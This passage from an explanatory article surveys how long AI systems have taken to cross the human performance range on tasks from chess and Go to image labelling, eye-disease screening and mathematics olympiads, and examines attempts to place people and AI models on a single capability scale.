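Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, had put rough numbers on that possibility. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware. For brains, she started from the same correlation of one third between size and intelligence. One standard deviation in brain size is about 10%, so doubling a brain's size would add about seven standard deviations in size and about two in intelligence, which she equated with roughly 300 Elo points. At 300 points per doubling, a system would cross the human range in chess in about seven doublings, against nearly 29 at the rate Thompson and colleagues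 measured. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any existing brain, and Grace called each of the correlations problematic. She leaned towards expecting a slow crossing, partly because a general system that combines many skills, each improving at its own pace, probably won't improve much faster than the skills do.

### After large language models

Large language models were a better test of the two views than chess, because one system attempts thousands of kinds of task. By 2025, critics of the narrow-range view were citing these models as a refutation, because the models had spent years between weak and strong human performance and the critics remembered predictions of a much faster passage. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had said that AI would probably at some point have a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

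Yudkowsky responded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. But he pointed out that AI had crossed it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, and had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. He added that this was one of the few questions on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won the bet, which was apparently about whether AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

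Some readers thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much. They argued that his 2008 essay was about how much room there is above Einstein, and that AI's slow progress below that level has no bearing on the question. One critic accepted this and withdrew the criticism. Yudkowsky replied that the critic didn't need to, because he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. That error doesn't affect his separate claim about the room above Einstein.

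Others blamed the delay on how developers train language models, which learn largely by imitating human text. Developers can collect billions of pages of ordinary writing from the web but have no comparable supply of work by geniuses, so on this view progress should be rapid up to an ordinary human level and slow after it. A system that learned in some other way might still cross the human range very quickly. Critics replied that the available measures showed no slowdown around the human level. The length of task that models could complete, measured in human working time, had kept growing at least as fast as before.

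People also disagreed about whether AI had begun to cross the human range. In 2025 one could still argue that AI couldn't replace even the worst practitioners of many professions, although it beat them at most of the individual tasks. On that view, years of progress on tests can't refute the narrow-range claim, because AI has yet to enter the range. But forecasters who can always move the starting point this way are no longer predicting when anything will happen.

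People who agree on every date can still disagree about who was right, because they compare the crossing time with different things. A crossing that takes 7% of AI's 75-year history lasts five and a quarter years. That is short compared with the roughly 70 years AI needed to reach the bottom of the range, but about 60 times as long as it seems to someone who expected a month. By Yudkowsky's measure, which is the share of AI's history, the 49 years that chess programs needed would still look long, at 65%. But this measure gives a year in the 1960s, when few people worked on AI and computers were weak, the same weight as a year of enormous investment. If the computing power developers use quadruples every year, it grows about a thousandfold in five years, so a small share of the time can account for a large share of the resources.

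Bostrom's version is true on any of these dates, because it requires only that AI take less time to cross the human range than it took to reach it. It would still have been true if the crossing had taken 50 years. For a government or an employer, whether the crossing takes 50 years, five years or one month matters far more than whether Bostrom was right.

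## How long has AI taken to cross it?

AI has taken from about two years to about 50 to cross the human range, depending on the task and on which events mark the start and the finish. Most of the dates come from a series of case studies by AI Impacts, six of which give the following times.

| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at about 800 Elo | 2006: a program's rating passes the best human's | 49 |
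| Go | Before 1987: programs beat beginners | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| English draughts | About 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion | About 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998: programs beat new players | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012: a program beats typical untrained people | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 |
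| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996: the first program is a little below expert level | 2016: a program matches eight eye doctors | 20 |

Some of these crossings are incomplete. The last row starts near expert level rather than beginner level, and several rows end at or near the level of a strong professional without showing that AI had passed the best human.

### Chess, Go and draughts

The start date for chess is less certain than the end date. AI Impacts took the 800 rating for 1957 from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but could not find his source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which would lengthen the crossing to 56 years.

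AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when a program called Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The highest human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2851. The comparison assumes that the Swedish list's ratings for machines are equivalent to FIDE's ratings for people. Rybka's 2902 is also above Carlsen's later record of 2882, so using that record instead wouldn't change the date. Most people would name 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which gives a crossing of 40 years. AI Impacts doesn't use that date because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

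AI Impacts gives two figures for how long chess programs had gone on improving past the best human by 2020: about 11 years in its summary and at least 14 in its detailed account. The 14 years run from 2006 to July 2020, when the top program was rated 3558. AI Impacts doesn't date the 11 years, but they would fit 2006 to 2017, when AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached a little under 3500. The 14-year figure is better because the Swedish list had programs rated above AlphaZero in both 2019 (3529) and 2020 (3558).

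Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur and professional dan grades. Early programs didn't play in tournaments and had no ranks, so AI Impacts relies on informed guesses, some of them from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. These guesses suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and perhaps well before. The first Go program dates from 1968, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years and at most 49.

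The end date is more certain. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to establish who is stronger, so AI Impacts adds a second result. In October a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 363 points. A player exactly as strong as the October version would have the same lead and would lose only 11% of games to the May version. So if the May version's real chance of beating Ke was above 11% per game, the October version was better than the best human.

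It very probably was, because a player with an 11% chance of winning each game wins two or more games out of three only about 3% of the time. This assumes that a lead over another program carries over to people, and a program might exploit weaknesses in its predecessor that Ke didn't share. But the May version had already won its match, so it is hard to argue for a date much later than 2017.

It is uncertain both when AI reached beginner level in English draughts (checkers) and when it surpassed the best human players. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), AI Impacts puts beginner level at about 1956 and no later than 1961, but calls its data, mostly from Wikipedia, somewhat unreliable. It reports that Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television in 1956, and part of the evidence that the program could play is a 15-point rise in IBM's share price after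 shareholders saw it. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer offers better evidence, writing that the program could easily defeat novices. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the country's foremost players, although Nealey's tournament results never justified that.

In 1994 Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title. The six draws suggest that Chinook was close to Tinsley's level, but they don't show that it was better. In 2007 Schaeffer's team worked out a way to play from the starting position that never loses. Grayson (2007) reported in *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that no living person can win a game against the program. AI therefore took between 33 years (1961 to 1994) and 51 years (1956 to 2007) to cross the human range.

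### StarCraft and poker

StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and command them in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. The start date of 1998, when the game came out, is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought it would have been possible from then on for a program to beat a new player without the hidden information that the game's built-in computer opponent receives.

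The crossing ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Korzekwa's table labels this level "superhuman", but Komincz seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the win shows only that AlphaStar was in the same class as top professionals. The match was also played in StarCraft II, a sequel, so the start and end of the crossing are measured in different games.

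Many observers also thought the match unfair because, they said, AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, judged the complaint mostly correct. DeepMind then limited a later version to 22 actions per five seconds and made it move the camera around the map as people do. Under those conditions it outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. The best players are in the remaining 0.2%, so even this result doesn't show that AlphaStar crossed the whole human range.

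In a game with no rating list, such as poker, the length of the crossing can depend heavily on the chosen start and end points. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up a question from AI Impacts, covers limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It counts 18 years, from 1997, when the program Loki played better than average, to 2015, when Cepheus became unbeatable. But Polaris, which dates from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals after narrowly losing to two others. If that win is enough, the crossing took about ten years. The program ORAC was probably better than a first-time player by 1983, and counting from then to 2015 gives 32 years.

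### Photographs and eye scans

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, a program could name five categories for each image and scored a point if one of them was right. AI took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to cross the human range on this task, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

Both ends of the human range are based on very few people. The low end is the median score of five untrained people, AI Impacts staff and some friends, who had no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, got 84.7%, which beat the median but not the best of the five. The high end is the score of one person, who practised on a few hundred images and then made errors on 5.1% of a sample of 1,500. The margin of error for that sample is about 1.1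 percentage points, so the 4.5% error rate that AI Impacts counts as the end of the crossing was not clearly better than the person's. By December 2015 a Microsoft network had reached 3.6%, which was clearly better.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance. It starts the crossing in 2013, when programs made about twice as many errors as people, and ends it in 2017, when they made half as many. That gives four years, which is close to AI Impacts' three but covers a different part of the range. Nobody knows how well the best human could do, because people don't spend years trying to master labelling photographs. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a very low error rate partly reflects success at predicting those mistakes.

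Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar. Doctors detect it by examining photographs of the eye, and researchers compare graders on two measures: sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they correctly clear. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives these figures:

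| Who graded the images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

Johnson puts the crossing at about ten years, but these dates are 20 years apart. The 1996 program already caught more disease than the average doctor, though it raised false alarms on 16.5% of healthy eyes, against the doctors' 5%. Google's program still raised slightly more false alarms than the doctors did, but it missed far fewer cases, and Johnson judged it to be on par with the eight ophthalmologists in Google's comparison. A trend line through the scores in between would be unreliable. A 2007 system caught 86% of cases and correctly cleared 77% of healthy eyes, which is worse than the 1996 program on both measures. Differences in the images and graders are a likelier explanation than programs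 getting worse over those 11 years.

When a program finishes crossing the range also depends on which doctors it has to beat. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* describes a study in which the algorithm clearly beat general ophthalmologists working without AI, and retina specialists did not do significantly better than the algorithm.

Programs that screen for diabetic retinopathy face a harder test in clinics than on a set of good photographs. The US first cleared one in 2018, after a trial with 900 primary care patients. In Thailand, a system matched retina specialists in community screening but rejected 8% to 39% of the images for poor quality, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Someone still has to examine the patients whose images a program rejects.

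### Competition mathematics

In competition mathematics, AI went from the level of strong American school students to a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in about two years. About 300,000 students a year enter the first round of the American contests, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). High scorers go on to an exam called the AIME, the best of those go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and six students eventually go to the IMO. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* estimates that about 7,000 American students qualify for the AIME each year, or 1 in 600 of their age group, and that an American gets a perfect score at the IMO only about once every two years.

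On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved an average of 1.8 of the 15 problems. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 11.1 with one attempt per problem, and 13.9 when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts. The higher score would have placed o1 among the top 500 students in the country and above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

A more specialised system had already done better on harder problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that in July 2024 two programs working together, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, earned 28 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The programs solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants managed, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. They also had easier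 conditions than the contestants. People first translated the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

Both advantages were gone a year later. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's Gemini read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit and earned 35 points. IMO coordinators graded the proofs, and the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI also announced 35 points, but had three former medallists grade its model's proofs, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The Express Tribune reported that 67 of the 630 students in the competition reached gold, so AI was now within roughly the top 11% of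 a select group.

The official grading covered only the proofs. Dolinar cautioned that organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved, according to AFP (2025). Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on approaching IMO questions.

Five contestants had perfect scores in 2025, so AI was still behind the best humans. It caught up in July 2026. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that RedNote, a Chinese social media company also called Xiaohongshu, and the technology company Huawei each announced a score of 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. RedNote said that it had prohibited any human intervention and that IMO organisers graded its solutions. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at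 maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits RedNote alone with AI's first perfect score.

Van Weelie (2026) points out in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that RedNote's result came from a version of its model inside a purpose-built system, which repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to check and improve them. That version was not the model RedNote released in August. Other models may not have needed so much help. The investor Deedy Das said that four leading models also got full marks when he gave them the questions, although the IMO did not grade those answers.

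The maximum score is 42, so a perfect score can show that AI is level with the best human contestants but not that it is above them. On MATH, the older set of competition problems described earlier, AI passed the human baseline much sooner. OpenAI reported 60.3% for GPT-4o, between the PhD student's 40% and the three-time Olympiad gold medallist's 90%. Later in 2024, o1 scored 94.8%, passing the gold medallist about two years before AI drew level with the best Olympiad contestants in 2026.

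The date would be different again for research mathematics. In June 2026 the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, and fell short of top mathematicians (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Within months AI had solved problems that no human had, such as the general Jacobian conjecture, which it disproved.

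AI improved almost as fast at programming contests. In simulated contests from the website Codeforces, GPT-4o earned an Elo rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors, and a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for programming earned 1807, better than 93%. Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that, a year later, Gemini performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of the main university contest and solved a problem that no university team could.

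In physics, *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) reports that a Gemini agent got a perfect score in all five runs on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. Earlier models had reached gold but scored below the best contestant. This result is weaker evidence than the mathematical one because Google released the model after the contest, so the solutions could have been in its training data.

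### Have crossings become shorter?

In these cases, the crossings that began later seem to have taken much less time. The two that began in the 1950s took about 40 and 50 years, and Go took more than 30. Retinopathy, poker and StarCraft, which all began between 1996 and 1998, took about 20 years each. ImageNet took three years, and the top of competition mathematics took about two.

But much of this pattern would appear even if nothing had changed, because the list contains only crossings that have finished. A crossing that began in 1998 can be on a list made in 2026 only if it took 28 years or less, and one that began in 2012 only if it took 14 or less. If AI entered the human range on some task in 1998 and is crossing it as slowly as it did in chess, the task won't be on the list until 2047. Sorting by finish date weakens the trend, since ImageNet's three-year crossing ended in 2015, two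 years before Go's much longer one. But that ordering has the opposite bias, because computers were so new that a crossing that ended in 1994 couldn't have lasted much more than 40 years.

The choice of tasks adds to the problem. Researchers can date a crossing only where someone kept scores, which favours games and contests, and these have little in common with most paid work. Tasks where AI is still below the human range, or stuck partway through it, are missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines worse than people at handling physical objects, except in specific tasks, so it gave no crossing time for that ability. Driving could be another long crossing.

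Chess took much longer than mathematics partly because the two ranges start at different levels. The 49 years in chess start with a beginner, while the two years in mathematics start with students who are already 1 in 600. A fairer comparison would use only the upper part of the chess range, such as from a professional's rating of 2200 to the record of 2882. At the average gain of 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues measured, those 682 points would take about 18 years, which is still about nine times as long as mathematics took.

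Programming is a better comparison because GPT-4o started near the bottom of the field. OpenAI's models rose from 808 to 1807 within 2024, a gain of 999 points that would take about 27 years at the pace of chess. Points from two different groups of players aren't strictly interchangeable. GPT-4o was also a general model, and if a specialised programming system was stronger at the time, as may have been the case, the best AI improved by less than OpenAI's own models did. Even so, different starting and ending ratings are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 27 years and one.

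Rising investment could explain much of the rest. AI Impacts' case studies record when programs reached each level but not how much money, labour or computing power it took. By Thompson and colleagues' figures for chess, crossing the human range takes between eight and nine tenfold increases in computing power, or about 60 years at the measured growth of 38% a year. The crossing actually took 49 years, so the figures are only a rough guide. If computing power had quadrupled every year, the same increases would have taken about 14 years.

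Paying for more attempts can also move a single model through the range. OpenAI entered a version of o1, which it had trained further for programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The second score isn't a fair comparison with people, who are held to the limit, but it means that a crossing can look years shorter if developers pay for more attempts.

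Even after these allowances, the recent crossings in mathematics and programming are remarkably fast. There is much less evidence that crossings in general have become shorter. To find out, researchers would need to choose a list of tasks in advance, record when AI enters the human range on each, and follow all of them, including those where AI stops improving.

Such a study would be harder now than in the days of chess programs. Samuel's draughts program could only play draughts, so its developer knew when it entered the range. Gemini reached gold-medal level in both mathematics and programming within a two-month period in 2025, and people can give the same model thousands of tasks that nobody has used to test AI. On many of them, it may already be well inside the human range, or above it, when first tested.

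## Can people and general AI models share one scale?

A general AI model enters the human range at different times on different tasks, so giving a single date for the whole model requires a scale that combines many tasks. The best-developed such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it from scores on dozens of benchmarks and uses it to compare AI models. In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to a version of the scale. The dates given earlier for when AI passed average people, skilled generalists and domain experts come from that study.

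### How the Rosetta Stone method works

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Weak models all score near 0% on it, strong ones all score near 100%, and the best models usually get from one end to the other within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-shaped curve, σ, links them:

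expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with ability, and it is steep when the questions are similarly hard. This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent, except that Elo's slope is fixed.

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For its public index, which has no maximum, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

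GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, shows how the formula works. In Epoch AI's published data, LLaMA-65B has an index of 111.7 and solved 54% of the problems, while GPT-4 has an index of 125.7 and solved 92%. The only curve of this shape through both points has a difficulty of about 110.7 and a slope of about 0.163. For Llama 2-70B, which has an index of 116.8, the curve predicts a score of σ(0.163 × 6.1), or 73%, and the actual score was 70%. It predicts 99.8% for GPT-5 and 99.97% for a model ten points stronger, so GSM8K is no longer useful for comparing such models.

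Harder tests extend the scale. On a mock version of the AIME, the mathematics exam described earlier, GPT-4 solved 1% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 87%. GPT-5 also solved 25% of FrontierMath, on which most earlier models scored close to zero. LLaMA-65B and GPT-5 share none of these three tests, but GPT-4 shares one with each. Links like this let the method compare models released years apart.

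### Groups of people as test-takers

The Policy Lab entered each group of people as if it were another AI model. It first removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people but were hard for AI, and kept mostly technical and scientific ones. The groups then came out in the expected order:

| Group | Estimated ability | Human scores behind the estimate | When AI's trend line crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
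| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | – |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% | October 2027 (forecast) |

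ScienceQA consists of school science questions, OSWorld tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and PRBench Finance consists of professional finance tasks. GeoBench tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. The study's list also includes a score for average people on TriviaQA, one of the eight benchmarks the study removed.

The dates come from a straight line fitted to the abilities of the three strongest models at each point in time, which rises by about 0.8 units a year. For the top tier, the Policy Lab gives a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but this treats 4.53 as exact and covers only the uncertainty in AI's progress.

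The human figures are much less certain than that. The five tiers are based on thirteen scores in total, and the scores within a tier mostly come from different people. The skilled generalist tier combines PhD students answering science questions outside their fields, graduates doing arithmetic, one computer science student doing competition mathematics, and undergraduates using unfamiliar software. The formula also doesn't correct for guessing, so the generalists' below-chance result on GPQA Diamond counts as an ordinary low score.

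The committee's 35% on FrontierMath pools the results of several teams, and its 79.6% on PRBench Finance measures how often experts agreed with one another, so no committee earned either score by taking an exam.

The top tier has the biggest problem. Its MATH score comes from the three-time Olympiad gold medallist mentioned earlier, its GeoBench score comes from a top player of the geography game, and neither person took the other's test. OpenAI's o1 beat the medallist's 90% on MATH in 2024. On a single scale, a person who scores below o1 on a test should rank below o1, so the MATH score cannot explain why the top performer is 1.7 units above GPT-5, a later and stronger model.

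GeoBench is almost certainly the explanation. The curve for MATH is nearly flat at the top, so even if the calculation greatly overestimates the medallist's ability, it predicts a score of at most 100%, which is only ten percentage points too high. The calculation can therefore place the tier wherever it best fits the GeoBench score. October 2027 is roughly when AI's general trend reaches an ability inferred from one person's skill at recognising places.

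GeoBench is also a poor choice for this purpose. Ho and colleagues name it as one of the tests that a model's overall ability predicts poorly, because Google's Gemini models do better on it than expected and several of Anthropic's Claude models do worse. An August 2026 revision to a list of human scores moved the gold medallist down to domain expert, so the top tier now consists of the GeoBench player and the best human rater on a set of reasoning puzzles.

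### Where newer models stand

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the strongest model in the Policy Lab's study, with a score of 2.81. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 had scored 161.0 on Epoch AI's index, well above GPT-5's 150.

Models that appear on both scales allow a rough conversion between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 2.54 on the Policy Lab's scale and 146.2 on Epoch's. Comparing it with GPT-5 gives about 14 Epoch points per Policy Lab unit, while comparing it with Claude 3 Opus, a weaker model from early 2024, gives about 18. At these rates, Claude Fable 5 would be between 3.4 and 3.6 on the Policy Lab's scale. Allowing for Epoch's interval for the model, 158 to 169, widens the range to about 3.3 to 4.2.

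AI has therefore passed the committee tier, probably in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, which has an index of 153.4. FrontierMath scores also support this. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the benchmark's first three tiers, far above the human teams' 35%. In June 2026, the model was still about a unit below the top performer. The Policy Lab's trend line would have put the best models at about 3.4 that month, so progress matched or slightly exceeded the forecast. This is evidence for the line's slope, but not for the estimate of 4.53 for the best human.

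### Why average people came out above experts

When the Policy Lab kept all the benchmarks, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. This happened because the method is designed to estimate a benchmark's difficulty from the test-takers' results, and nearly all the test-takers are AI models. A benchmark therefore counts as difficult mainly when AI models do badly on it. Some benchmarks are hard for AI because their designers looked for tasks that are trivial for people but not for machines, and the method gives a high ability score to anyone who does well on them.

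An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the method gives a set of visual puzzles a difficulty of 2.5, because AI models struggle with them, and gives a science exam a difficulty of 2.0. Both have a slope of 2. Average people score 95% on the puzzles, which implies an ability of about 4.0. Experts score 75% on the exam, which implies about 2.5. The experts would presumably have scored at least 95% on the puzzles too, but nobody gave them the puzzles. The method therefore places them about 1.5 units below the average people, even though they would beat those people on the exam.

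The real data have the same gap. Three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a test of intuition about moving objects in pictures, and nine people without special training scored 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The domain experts have no score on either. To see how much this mattered, the Policy Lab filled in some of the missing results by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than seemed right. The Policy Lab thinks scores for average people on hard benchmarks would probably fix this.

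More data could rank people correctly, but it couldn't put people and AI on one scale. In the formula, a higher ability means a higher expected score on every benchmark, so a model that beats average people on one test should beat them on all. Yet most people score almost perfectly on VPCT and close to chance on GPQA, and for years many AI models did the reverse. No pair of ability scores, one for people and one for a model, can reproduce both results.

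This unevenness in AI's abilities compared with a human's is called jaggedness. Human skills tend to come in a fixed order. A chemist who can solve a doctoral-level problem can also tell which way a ball will roll, so an employer who tests the harder skill learns something about the easier one. An AI model may have the first skill without the second. The Policy Lab took out much of this unevenness by removing eight benchmarks. That is reasonable if the question is about technical and scientific tests, but the crossing dates then leave out many of the tasks on which AI was weakest.

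One reader objected that the claims could not be true as stated, because average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab agreed that its results don't show that AI can replace people in their jobs, but replied that real experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the leading models. Both are right, and the confusion comes from the label "average human", which suggests a person's overall ability but is based on two exam scores.

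### The case against a single line of intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any ranking of intelligence on a single line is partly arbitrary, a problem that more data would not solve. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are an enormous number of both, and a system can be excellent with some and hopeless with others. To turn this into one number, someone has to list the tasks, decide how much each one counts and add up the results. If one set of weights gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally reasonable set will give a very different score.

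They add that people tend to test machines on tasks that people value and in places where people function well, which favours us. A dolphin that judged us by our skill at echolocation would find us very limited. In their view, treating human abilities as the standard for general intelligence makes the same mistake and makes "human level" a vague target that people move whenever a machine reaches it.

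Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who rejects the idea that AI must become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. She calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they are far better than people at some things and worse at others. Someone who accepts a single scale could reply that a system on its way to superintelligence must still match a human overall at some point, just as every climber passes the three-quarter mark on a mountain, whichever route they take. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that there is no well-defined summit, and so no three-quarter mark.

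Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike the human one. They cite experiments from 2019 on image-recognition systems that mislabel a picture after a change no person can see. The systems turned out to be responding consistently to real features of the image that people don't notice. Critics have often inferred from such errors that the systems understand nothing, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence. Equally, a high score on an IQ test shows little about an AI's other abilities, even though such scores may go along with other skills in humans.

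### How much one number predicts

Among AI models, a single ability estimate for each model predicts a great deal. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues account for 71% of the variation in scores on average, and this rises to 81% on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Their ability estimates also predict how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time, which was not part of the data used to calculate them. The estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

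The method infers the weights from the pattern of scores, rather than having someone choose them by hand, as the philosophers' argument supposes. Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random, 100 times over. The estimated pace of progress at the frontier was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the 0.55 they found with the full set. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated, but the correlations are strong for these models on these benchmarks.

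The rest partly reflects models' different strengths and weaknesses. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that two factors explain most of the differences in scores. The first is close to the general ability that Ho and colleagues measure. The second is "Claudiness", a pattern common in Claude models of being strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

But the correlations hold within a particular population, made up mostly of language models that their developers trained in similar ways. Newer models also tend to be built with more computing power and better methods, which helps with almost everything at once. Many of the benchmarks test mathematics or reasoning. A chess program would score close to zero on nearly all of them, and Epoch warns that a specialised system can get a low index despite being very capable in its field. The philosophers' point about IQ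 therefore applies in reverse. IQ summarises abilities that go together in people, as the Epoch index does for language models. This doesn't imply that the same abilities go together in both, and the reversed ranking of average people and experts is direct evidence that they don't.

So the index is a good way to compare general models with one another. The philosophers' objection is weak against that use but much stronger against putting people on the same scale.

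### From one line to several

One alternative is to use several separate scales. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published nine indicators of AI capability based on human psychology, each with five levels. It put current systems at level 2 or 3 on all nine. Readers can see where AI is weak, but they don't get an overall date.

Researchers have also extended the Rosetta Stone method to give every model and every group of people four abilities. In a version from August 2026, the calculation sorted the benchmarks into abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks carried out by AI agents, and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores that it had not seen better than a single number did, and it could include the benchmarks that are easy for people. The results for the first three were very different:

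| Ability | Best AI models in August 2026 | Next crossings, if trends continue |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | – |
| Abstract puzzles | About level with skilled generalists | Domain experts in spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Long practical tasks | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |

These dates are fragile too. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the researchers had to assume the order of the human groups in the calculation, with experts at least as good as generalists, and generalists at least as good as average people, on every ability. Six of ten runs gave the results in the table. In the other four, AI was still below average people on abstract puzzles but close to passing every human group on long practical tasks. Most of the scientific tests reward knowing facts across a field, which is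 easier for a language model than doing research.

### What a single crossing date can mean

A claim such as "AI passed domain experts in May 2025" means that, on a stated set of tests, the trend in the best models' ability reached the level estimated from experts' scores. It doesn't imply that AI beat experts on every test in the set, or on any test outside it. If the tests and groups are kept the same, such dates can show whether progress is ahead of a forecast, as the comparison with Claude Fable 5 did.

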